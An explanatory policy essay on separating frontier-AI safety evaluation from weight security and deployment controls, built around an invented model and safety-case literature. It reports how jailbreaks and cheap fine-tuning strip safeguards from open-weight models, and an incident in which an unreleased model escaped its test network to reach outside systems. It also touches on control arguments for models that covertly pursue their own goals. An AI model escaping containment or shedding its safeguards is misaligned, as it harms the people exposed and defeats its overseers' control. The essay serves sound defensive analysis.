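# Separating AI Model Safety Evaluation from Weight Security and Deployment Controls

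## Safety evaluation, weight security and deployment controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before a company puts one into service, it has to arrange safety evaluation, weight security and deployment controls. Testers carry out the safety evaluation, measuring the model's abilities and behaviour and checking how well its safeguards work. Security engineers handle weight security, which keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying or altering the numbers that make up the model. Product and operations teams build the deployment controls, which are the access rules, filters, monitoring and limits on tools and network access around the running model.

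Some legal regimes assign safety evaluation, weight security and deployment controls to one reviewer. Others divide them among agencies, outside testers and the company, which seems natural because they require different skills. But the assessments depend on one another. For example, a finding that a model is safe behind a filter is of little use if someone can steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

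### One model, from first checkpoint to public service

Larch is an invented model whose specification comes from an illustrative sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). It has one trillion parameters, its initial training uses 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it is eventually offered as a service that anyone with a free online account can use.

Larch starts with pre-training, in which a model absorbs patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that stage. A checkpoint consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts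 to set the strength of the connections in the network. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies that file can run or alter Larch without repeating the training.

So weight security has to begin with the first checkpoint worth stealing, well before there is a product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists typical measures: encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and access controls and inspections at the sites that house the machines. The developer normally does this work and hires auditors and penetration testers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) to check it. Some developers train on their own computers and others rent from specialised providers. If Larch's developer rents, a cloud host controls physical access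 to the machines, so the developer's security depends partly on the host's.

In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer makes the raw model useful and teaches it to refuse some requests, alternating between training and testing. Most safety evaluation happens around this stage. The developer might test whether Larch gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological weapon, which is roughly how OpenAI defines the middle of its three tiers of chemical and biological risk. The developer's own staff run such tests first. Outside testers may follow, but OpenAI does not commit to involving them, saying only that it "may" seek their input.

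A government can also be the outside tester. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Laboratories also hand over versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These versions are useful because when a model refuses a question, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered. But CAISI would then examine a different version of Larch from the one the public will use. Its result would be evidence about Larch's capabilities, and somebody else would have to show that the safeguards work.

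While testers find out whether Larch can break into computers, Larch is running on some network with some set of permissions. Those limits are effectively deployment controls, even though deployment may be months away. The same is true of the limits in place while only the developer's staff use the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about this period.

For the public launch, the developer combines the model with a chat interface, filters and other software. In a simple deployment control sketched by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors activity on the service and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. When a business customer then connects Larch to its own database, some of the control passes to the customer. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal software project,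 who favours publishing model weights, describes this handover well. A model can generate a command to delete records, but the people who built the product set the permissions that determine whether the command runs.

The reviews continue after launch. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether its most capable ones need an updated report. Where a law requires such reports, a regulator may read them. Much of what the regulator knows about Larch then depends on what the developer has chosen to test and write down.

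### A safety case holds for a stated use and place

A safety case is the usual proposal for combining this evidence. Buhl and colleagues define it as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is "safe enough" in the setting where people will use it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It later spread to aviation, defence and other fields. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides.

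Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For Larch, the objective could be the one in their sketch, a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument, called an inability argument, is that Larch could not cause such harm even if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue from safeguards instead. The evidence includes test results and reports from red-teamers, who search for ways to make the model misbehave. The scope records how Larch was built, who can access it and how long the case lasts. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

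*Safety Cases* (2024) similarly limits the argument to a whole system of models, ordinary software and people, in a specific setting and for a specific period. Its example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over that period is 0.1%, ten thousand times the yearly figure in the other sketch. The two works define the harm differently and neither offers its number as a standard, but the gap gives some idea of how unsettled the practice was in 2024.

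The scope of a safety case can depend on weight security. Suppose Larch's case describes access through the developer's online service, with the AI assistant monitoring it. That description is true only while nobody else has the weights. If the weights were stolen, the test results would still be accurate, but the situation would fall outside the argument's scope. The assumptions that Buhl and colleagues write into their sketch concern growth in capability, not theft. It is only a sketch, and they do not claim that a case of this kind would be sufficient. Still, a reviewer could read all of it without finding the condition on which much of it depends. Such a condition can be called an environment assumption, which is something about security or deployment that a safety case relies on but does not itself prove.

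A new use can take a model outside the scope, just as theft can. Larch might be safe enough as a chat service but quite unsafe as an agent with a company's passwords and an open internet connection, even though the weights are identical in both uses.

### Where safety ends and security begins

Agencies and standards bodies often divide the work according to whether a problem concerns safety or security. In engineering, safety usually concerns harm caused by the system, and security concerns protecting the system from an adversary. Researchers have drawn this distinction in at least two ways, which do not quite match when applied to AI.

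In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes to detect errors caused by noise. The checksum doesn't protect against someone who deliberately alters the message, because that person can compute a new one. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

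Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety, which protects the outside world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They add that safety engineers can estimate accident rates from data because those rates are fairly stable, whereas attackers adapt. This difference matters a good deal when dividing up reviews, because a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. If Larch's testers report that it gave a dangerous answer in one of a million ordinary conversations, that result helps in estimating the risk of accidents but is close to useless for estimating the risk from attackers.

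Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition of safety that includes harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction. The choice of definition can matter a great deal when someone uses it to assign a budget or a legal duty, as three cases show.

In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets past Larch's trained refusals and obtains instructions for a weapon. Lin and colleagues would count this under security because the user intends an attack. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, it is misuse and therefore a safety matter. Qi and colleagues argue that a guardrail that breaks under attack is a security failure even if today's answer is harmless, because later models will have more dangerous answers to give. They were replying to critics who dismissed jailbreaks because the bomb-making answers they produced were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues' argument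 seems right, and it means that a jailbreak can be a serious security finding and a minor safety finding at once. If separate agencies handle "safety" and "security", the first may study only accidents and the second only break-ins, leaving jailbreaks untested. Qi and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch between what researchers mean by a word and what policymakers understand by it. Jailbreak testing probably fits best within safety evaluation because it measures safeguards, provided that the testers think like attackers.

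Stealing a model is universally treated as a security matter, but the harm that follows also concerns safety. Qi and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a security failure and ends in damage to the outside world. The essay on dri.es explains that once weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the copies, watch how people use them or make sure that the safeguards stay in place. The essay is about deliberate publication, but the same would be true of a stolen copy of Larch, and the developer might not know that the copy exists. The account rules and the monitoring assistant would not cover it, because they operate on the developer's servers. A security team that considers only what the file is worth to the company, without asking the evaluators what Larch can do, may well protect it too lightly.

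**A model that attacks its own surroundings.** Suppose that Larch, during a test of its hacking ability, escapes the test network and enters another company's computers. This is a safety failure by intent, because no human attacker is involved, and by Qi and colleagues' main distinction, because the harm goes outward. But the other company will call it a break-in, and the remedies come from security engineering. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened sandboxing (the isolation of a running program), network access and permissions in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's framework from that May covers the problem in two places. Its risk assessment chapter treats loss of control over a model as a systemic risk, while its security chapter,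 under insider threats, requires models to run in a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic. *For Policy's Sake*, an informal post by a corporate lawyer who asks technical readers for corrections, puts agents that copy themselves out under security without further comment. Such cases are awkward to classify because the model can be both the system under protection and the adversary.

### Separate documents, separate reviewers, separate times

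People who argue about "separating" safety from security often mean different things, and some may mean separate documents. OpenAI's framework has separate chapters for safety mitigations and security, and the company has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, but it puts the results for each model in a single Safety and Security Model Report. Separate documents are mostly harmless if the same people read both. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to integrate them.

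Using separate reviewers is a bigger step, because each may see only part of the evidence. The usual precedent is nuclear power. Qi and colleagues report that governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, with different laws and different rules on sharing information, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more. In Larch's case, an evaluator at one agency might know that the model can find unknown software flaws, while the data centre's inspector lacks the clearance to be told.

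Two agencies can also end up doing the same review, which is a different problem. In August 2026, the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The National Security Agency took a key role in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), although CAISI was already testing models for similar dangers. Weight security is still largely in company hands, judging by *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), which demands that Washington treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

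Separation in time can also undermine a review, even when one reviewer reads one document. Suppose a reviewer approves Larch in June on the understanding that the weights will stay in a particular data centre, and in September the developer moves them to a cheaper host. The June conclusion no longer describes Larch, even though nobody made a false statement or divided the review. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification.

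Feakins and colleagues object to writing the safety case only when a deployment decision is due, and to splitting it into pieces such as a separate "pretraining safety case". They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument. The analogy has some force, but AI developers understand their product far less well than engine makers do, and may not be able to honestly write a full design-stage argument. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry, although practitioners mostly believe they are.

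Splitting the reviews raises the question of who is responsible. The essay on dri.es proposes that responsibility should follow control, with each party answering for the choices it could have made differently. This works tolerably well for Larch's customer, which set the permissions on its own database. It is harder to apply when the evaluator relied on a security assurance it could not check and the security team had never seen the evaluation.

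The other question is whether the safety review can come first. Larch's evaluators could start now, long before anyone has decided which attackers the data centre must withstand. People in the field often express that choice on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. The evaluators could even write a conditional safety case, whose conclusion holds only if a list of assumptions about the environment is true. Whether a regulator should accept it depends on how many of the findings rely on those assumptions and whether anyone is required to check them later.

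## Which safety findings still hold if the weights are stolen

How many of Larch's safety findings still hold if the weights are stolen depends mostly on which argument its developer makes. If the developer argues that Larch is too weak to cause the harm, the finding may still hold, provided the testers allowed for what a thief could do with the weights. If the developer argues that Larch is dangerous but well guarded, the finding is less likely to hold, because most of the safeguards run on the developer's servers and would not apply to a stolen copy.

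A thief can modify Larch as well as run it unwatched. *Structured access* (2022), an early work on offering models through controlled interfaces, warns that someone with a local copy can fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or remove the developer's safety features.

### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* breaks the inability argument into six premises, and theft affects them quite differently:

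1. A red team has worked out how users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model. This survives theft, because the red team has already assumed away every control.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real thing. The link between test and harm doesn't depend on who holds the weights.
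3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it to pass them. This premise does most of the work after a theft. Testers who only typed prompts into Larch have measured what a customer gets, and a thief gets more.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. A thief with better data or more patience than the testers could prove this wrong.
5. The model will stay incapable for as long as the case lasts, even as it learns or people modify it. Theft weakens this a lot, because the modifying is now out of the developer's hands.
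6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies. Anyone able to steal weights from a frontier developer may well be better than the attackers the red team had in mind.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer in their template claims that the model is not capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". In the main example, the concern is that the model could help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Testers check this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort to bring out the model's abilities if the attacker is unsophisticated, but want state-of-the-art effort, including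 fine-tuning, if the attacker is skilled.

That is reasonable for a hosted model, but a result that holds for non-experts using a website is weak evidence about what an intelligence service could do with the weights. Goemans and colleagues list a related "defeater", their term for a reason an argument might fail: a state may have a private database of software flaws to train on that the testers lack. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for such surprises.

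Part of the safety case template from Goemans and colleagues would also fail if the weights were stolen. The template divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which testers can list and test for, and novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring how people use the model, revising the safety case when something new turns up, and taking the model offline in an emergency. None of this works on a stolen copy. So a document with "inability" in its title can also contain a safeguards argument, and a reviewer who reads only the title would miss that it depends on weight security.

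Two arguments in *Safety Cases* have the same dependence. A developer can support the claim that a model will stay incapable by monitoring its capabilities after launch, or by watching for improvements in scaffolding (the software that people build around a model to make it more effective). The paper notes that both methods require secure weights, since their purpose is to let the developer withdraw the model.

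Alternatively, testers can establish a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. Several years of improvement in other people's tools would then probably still leave it harmless. The margin has to be larger for a model that someone might steal, because a thief can keep using the copy after the safety case expires. After a theft, Larch's developer could still write the new case due after a year, but couldn't withdraw the stolen copy if that case no longer showed that the model was safe.

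Margins of this kind also get harder to show as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially very strong but says they scale poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Inability arguments still hold if the weights are stolen, but they are least likely to be available for the models most worth stealing.

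*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quantifies confidence in a fragment of the cyber template. All seven of the fragment's components had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. If an eighth component were that nobody steals the weights while the case is in force, and the reviewer were 95% sure of it, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 90%. This calculation simplifies by treating the components as independent, but it gives an idea of how much a single unexamined assumption can reduce confidence in the conclusion.

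### The safeguards argument

If Larch were more capable, its developer would need a safety case like the one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The hypothetical developer in that paper has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The argument has three main claims.

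The developer first claims that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one path to harm. Experts support this using capability test results. Theft weakens the claim, because the people who now have the model may not be novices and can train it for other purposes.

The central claim is that the risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies. To support this claim, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, the developer records how long this takes, and experts estimate how many real attackers would persist for that long. All of this remains true after a theft, but the claim no longer applies because its condition is no longer met.

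The safety case then depends entirely on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The developer supports this claim with its own commitment to keep testing and repairing the safeguards, and with a single sentence saying that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That sentence is effectively the weight-security section of the safety case. It is an environment assumption, and red-teaming for jailbreaks produces no evidence for or against it.

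The developer in the example uses six safeguards:

- training the model to refuse
- identity checks on users
- classifiers that screen requests and answers
- account bans and reports to the police
- cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks
- updates every 24 hours to fix the jailbreaks that turn up

Only the refusal training is entirely in the weights. The updates are partly in the weights because they retrain the model as well as the classifiers, so a stolen copy would include fixes to the model made before the theft but not later ones.

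The work also contains a model of yearly risk. It multiplies the number of attempts people make in a year by the damage a success would cause and by the average chance of success, which grows with the hours a person puts in. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI assistant. In this model, safeguards only add to the time a user needs. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model needs 100 hours to reach a 10% chance of success, and getting round the safeguards for the same answers takes another 300 hours. The novice then needs 400 hours to reach 10%, and most people would have given up by that point. If the weights are stolen, the extra 300 hours shrink to the time it takes to remove the refusals, and one person can do that for everyone else.

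A simulation in the same work shows why losing control of the model matters as much as losing the filters. It models the publication of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who promises to react within one month would have time to repair the safeguards or, at worst, restrict access. If the weights were stolen and widely shared, the risk would start to climb in much the same way, but the developer could no longer restrict access.

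Two other kinds of argument have the same weakness. A control argument holds that restrictions such as monitoring and isolation would stop a model from causing the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* lists secured weights as a prerequisite for this argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that might covertly pursue their own goals, adds that control can also fail if the key insights for rebuilding the system leak. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that a capable model reliably behaves well. This argument doesn't depend on servers or staff, but it is still vulnerable to theft because the good behaviour comes from training, and a thief can retrain the weights.

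### How long trained-in safeguards last

Researchers can study this without a real theft by using open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. They can measure how much effort it takes to undo such a model's safety training.

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) carries a Financial Times report on tests that the FT ran in May 2026 with Alice, an AI safety group. The FT removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a toxin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code to steal credit card details.

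The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

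This is good evidence that removal is quick and needs little skill, but weaker evidence about how dangerous it is. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, refusal rates before and after removal, or an expert's opinion on whether the answers would have worked, and the download figures come from the tool's creator. A lethal dose is also the sort of fact found in reference books.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much more systematic test, trying nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models. Five of these were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far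 the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit, some of the resulting models complied with everything but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. With the limit in place, the result means a thief could remove the refusals and keep most of the model's ability. The main test covered models of up to eight billion parameters, so "leading" is a somewhat generous description in the University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

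Hossain and colleagues also point out that developers of hardened models often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other people attack the same defences, the best hold for several hundred steps. A reviewer should probably give little weight to a developer's own durability figure until someone else has tried to break the defence.

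**Removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal.** A model can't reveal what it never learned, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed roughly 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biology and no worse on other tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

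Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost only about $50 in computing. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then measured how much further training restored the lost performance. At the largest size, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79.

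Recovery cost three to six times as much for the model with 3 billion parameters as for the one with 650 million. Nobody has shown that this trend carries over to a language model like Larch, which is more than 300 times larger than the bigger of the two. But even a thousandfold increase would put the cost below $80,000, while a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The novice with $30,000 could not afford that, but could use the result if one other person paid for it and shared it.

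Data may be a greater obstacle than money. Maiwald and colleagues already had the removed sequences, but they note that a suitable dataset may not always be available and that some attackers lack the skill to use one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and that no defence they tried withstood combined attacks. Filtering therefore offers some protection against a thief with few resources, but it would probably cause only a minor delay for a state that had stolen the weights.

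### What theft adds to the yearly risk

A rough formula helps to compare the value of better safeguards with the value of better weight security. Let H be the harm to expect in a year if Larch had no safeguards, f the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent, and p the chance that someone steals the weights during the year. Then, approximately:

yearly risk = H(1 − f) + pH

The first term is the harm that gets past the safeguards on the developer's service. The second is the expected harm from a stolen copy, assuming no safeguard survives the theft. The formula slightly overcounts because, in a year with a theft, it adds the leftover harm from the hosted service to a figure that is already the full H. The error is negligible for small values of p.

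Take H = 100 in some unit of harm. The numbers are invented:

| Harm prevented by safeguards (f) | Yearly chance of theft (p) | Risk from the hosted service | Risk from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Making the safeguards ten times better, from the first row to the second, lowers the total by only 15%. Cutting the chance of theft to a fifth lowers the total by two thirds. In general, once the share of harm that gets past the safeguards is smaller than the chance of theft, improving the safeguards further can't lower the total much. A safety team that reviews only the hosted service would see its part of the risk fall from 1 to 0.1 and might think that little risk remained.

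The lesson reverses if the safeguards are poor. With f at 70%, the hosted service contributes 30 and theft only 5, so the developer should fix the safeguards first. A value that low may be realistic. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* reports the pilot run of a counter-terrorism benchmark, in which almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to a user posing as a terrorist, even with the guardrails in place. The share of responses that help doesn't directly measure the share of harm that gets through, but the result is a reason not to assume that f is 99%.

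In the model from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, H corresponds to the risk the assistant adds before any safeguards, and H(1 − f) to the risk it adds once they are in place. The example estimates both quantities in depth, but its model has no term for theft.

The most important thing the formula leaves out is that a theft can't be undone. A jailbreak raises the risk only until the developer fixes it, but a stolen copy still exists the next year. If the chance of theft is 5% each year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights by the end of five years is about 23%. If a stolen copy stayed just as dangerous over that time, the risk in the fifth year would be between 23 and 24, not 6. With a 1% chance of theft each year, it would be about 6.

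But the old copy would probably become less dangerous as defenders adapt and other models catch up. According to the Financial Times' report, open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. After that, a thief may have little that other people can't download, so most of the extra harm from a theft would come before then.

The formula also treats H and p as unrelated, although a more dangerous model is a more attractive target. And it assumes that stolen weights do as much harm as an unguarded public service would. A spy agency might keep its copy secret and use it for a few operations, in which case the expected harm could be well below H. If a criminal group posted its copy online, the expected harm could be close to H. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes this second case, in which the thief strips the safeguards and distributes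 an unrestricted version at scale.

An average also doesn't distinguish steady harm from rare, severe harm. Losing 5 every year and having a 5% chance each year of losing 100 have the same average, but a regulator mainly concerned with catastrophe would treat them differently.

Finally, p is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Any estimate of p is a judgement about how well the developer's defences, which RAND's security levels grade, match the attackers it might face. If a theft goes unnoticed, the developer will keep reporting a risk of 1 from its well-guarded service.

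### Publishing the weights on purpose

Deliberate open-weight release is the limiting case, because outsiders are certain to have the weights and can use the model without going through the developer's service. The risk is then H minus whatever harm the trained-in safeguards still prevent. A safety case for release therefore has to rest mainly on the model's inability to cause harm or on benefits that outweigh the harm.

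Toh and Jain (2026) oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, but their paper, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, gives a fair list of the benefits of release. These include private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Some research on safeguards also depends on access to weights. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights of 21 models to tamper with them. Sirisha Rambhatla, a member of that team, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability" despite what the team found.

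The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, count nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost double the number a year earlier. They admit that few studies examine what open-weight models in particular add to the economy.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) offers a different defence, arguing that restricting release addresses the wrong problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and in one experiment researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model that way for less than 20 cents. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that hosting is enough. But as Toh and Jain reply, a company can detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the customer, and it can do neither once the weights are public.

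The case against release is mostly about this loss of control. Licence terms do little to restore it because they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the licence. Toh and Jain add that testers evaluate one model, which other people then alter, combine with other models and connect to new tools. The original evaluation doesn't cover the resulting systems, and nobody has to test them before use. Because these effects cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

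The balance depends largely on H. The loss of control hardly matters for a small model that can't do much harm, so the benefits should outweigh it, as Toh and Jain accept, but it matters a great deal for a model that could help a novice build a weapon. Toh and Jain, like Özcan and colleagues, propose tiers, with open release for weaker models and stricter conditions as capability rises. One of Toh and Jain's tests is whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. On the evidence from Hossain and colleagues, few if any current models would pass.

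OpenAI tried a more practical approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model before release to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This kind of inability argument still holds if the weights are stolen, because it accounts for further training. Özcan and colleagues object that if each developer needs only to show that its model is little worse than the last one released, the accepted level of danger can rise without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI also made the judgement under its own framework, with no outside oversight.

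Theft is worse than release in some respects. It gives the public none of the benefits of openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that stolen weights would carry similar risks to open ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A company that plans to publish a model can filter the training data and test what an attacker could do with the model, whereas a company that expects to keep the weights may have relied on its monitoring. Larch's developer could reduce this gap by running the malicious fine-tuning test on Larch as well, even if it doesn't intend to publish the model. The test would estimate what a thief would gain, which the people who protect the weights need to know.

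## How the required level of security is set

The more harm a thief could do with Larch, the better its developer has to protect the weights. The developer first has to decide which attackers to protect them from, because a data centre that keeps out a hobbyist may not keep out an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacker each should withstand.

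### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. As a starting point, they placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

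| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
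| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights in use, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

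SL3 covers insiders even though they may have no budget, because their access makes up for it. SL2 does not cover them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore truthfully report SL2 without being protected against its own staff.

A system can meet any of these levels and still be breached. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it faces. RAND also doesn't convert the levels into a yearly chance of theft, the number needed for a safety case. The 20% cut-off applies to a single operation, and RAND warns that the odds rise with repeated attempts. A method with a 10% chance of working would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, though the method might be only one step in a longer attack.

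The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore offers the lists as rough benchmarks, not as a standard. A regulator that wrote "SL4" into a rule would still have to specify who judges whether a company has reached it.

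The scale covers theft of the weights but not tampering with them. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added a parallel set of five levels for the techniques and design knowledge that drive AI progress, which the original scale did not cover. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of them. The newer study lists 44 methods of attack. Like the older one, it describes what protection against a given attacker would require but does not specify which attacker to defend against.

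### What makes a model need more protection

The choice depends mainly on what the model can do, who would want it, how many copies exist and how long it stays valuable.

The required level of security depends most on the model's capability. If Larch could do no more than models that anyone can download, its theft would mainly hurt the developer, which could weigh the cost of security like any other business expense. But if it could help a novice build a biological weapon, even a small criminal group with a copy would be dangerous, and SL2 would be too low. Capability also affects who will try to steal a model. One that can find unknown software flaws is directly useful to an intelligence service, the kind of attacker RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to defend against.

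Some of the models most attractive to thieves may never be released to the public. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5. They argue that, by that stage, a model's economic value comes more from its research inside the company than from paying customers. A rule that requires strong security only before a public launch could therefore miss the model that most needs it.

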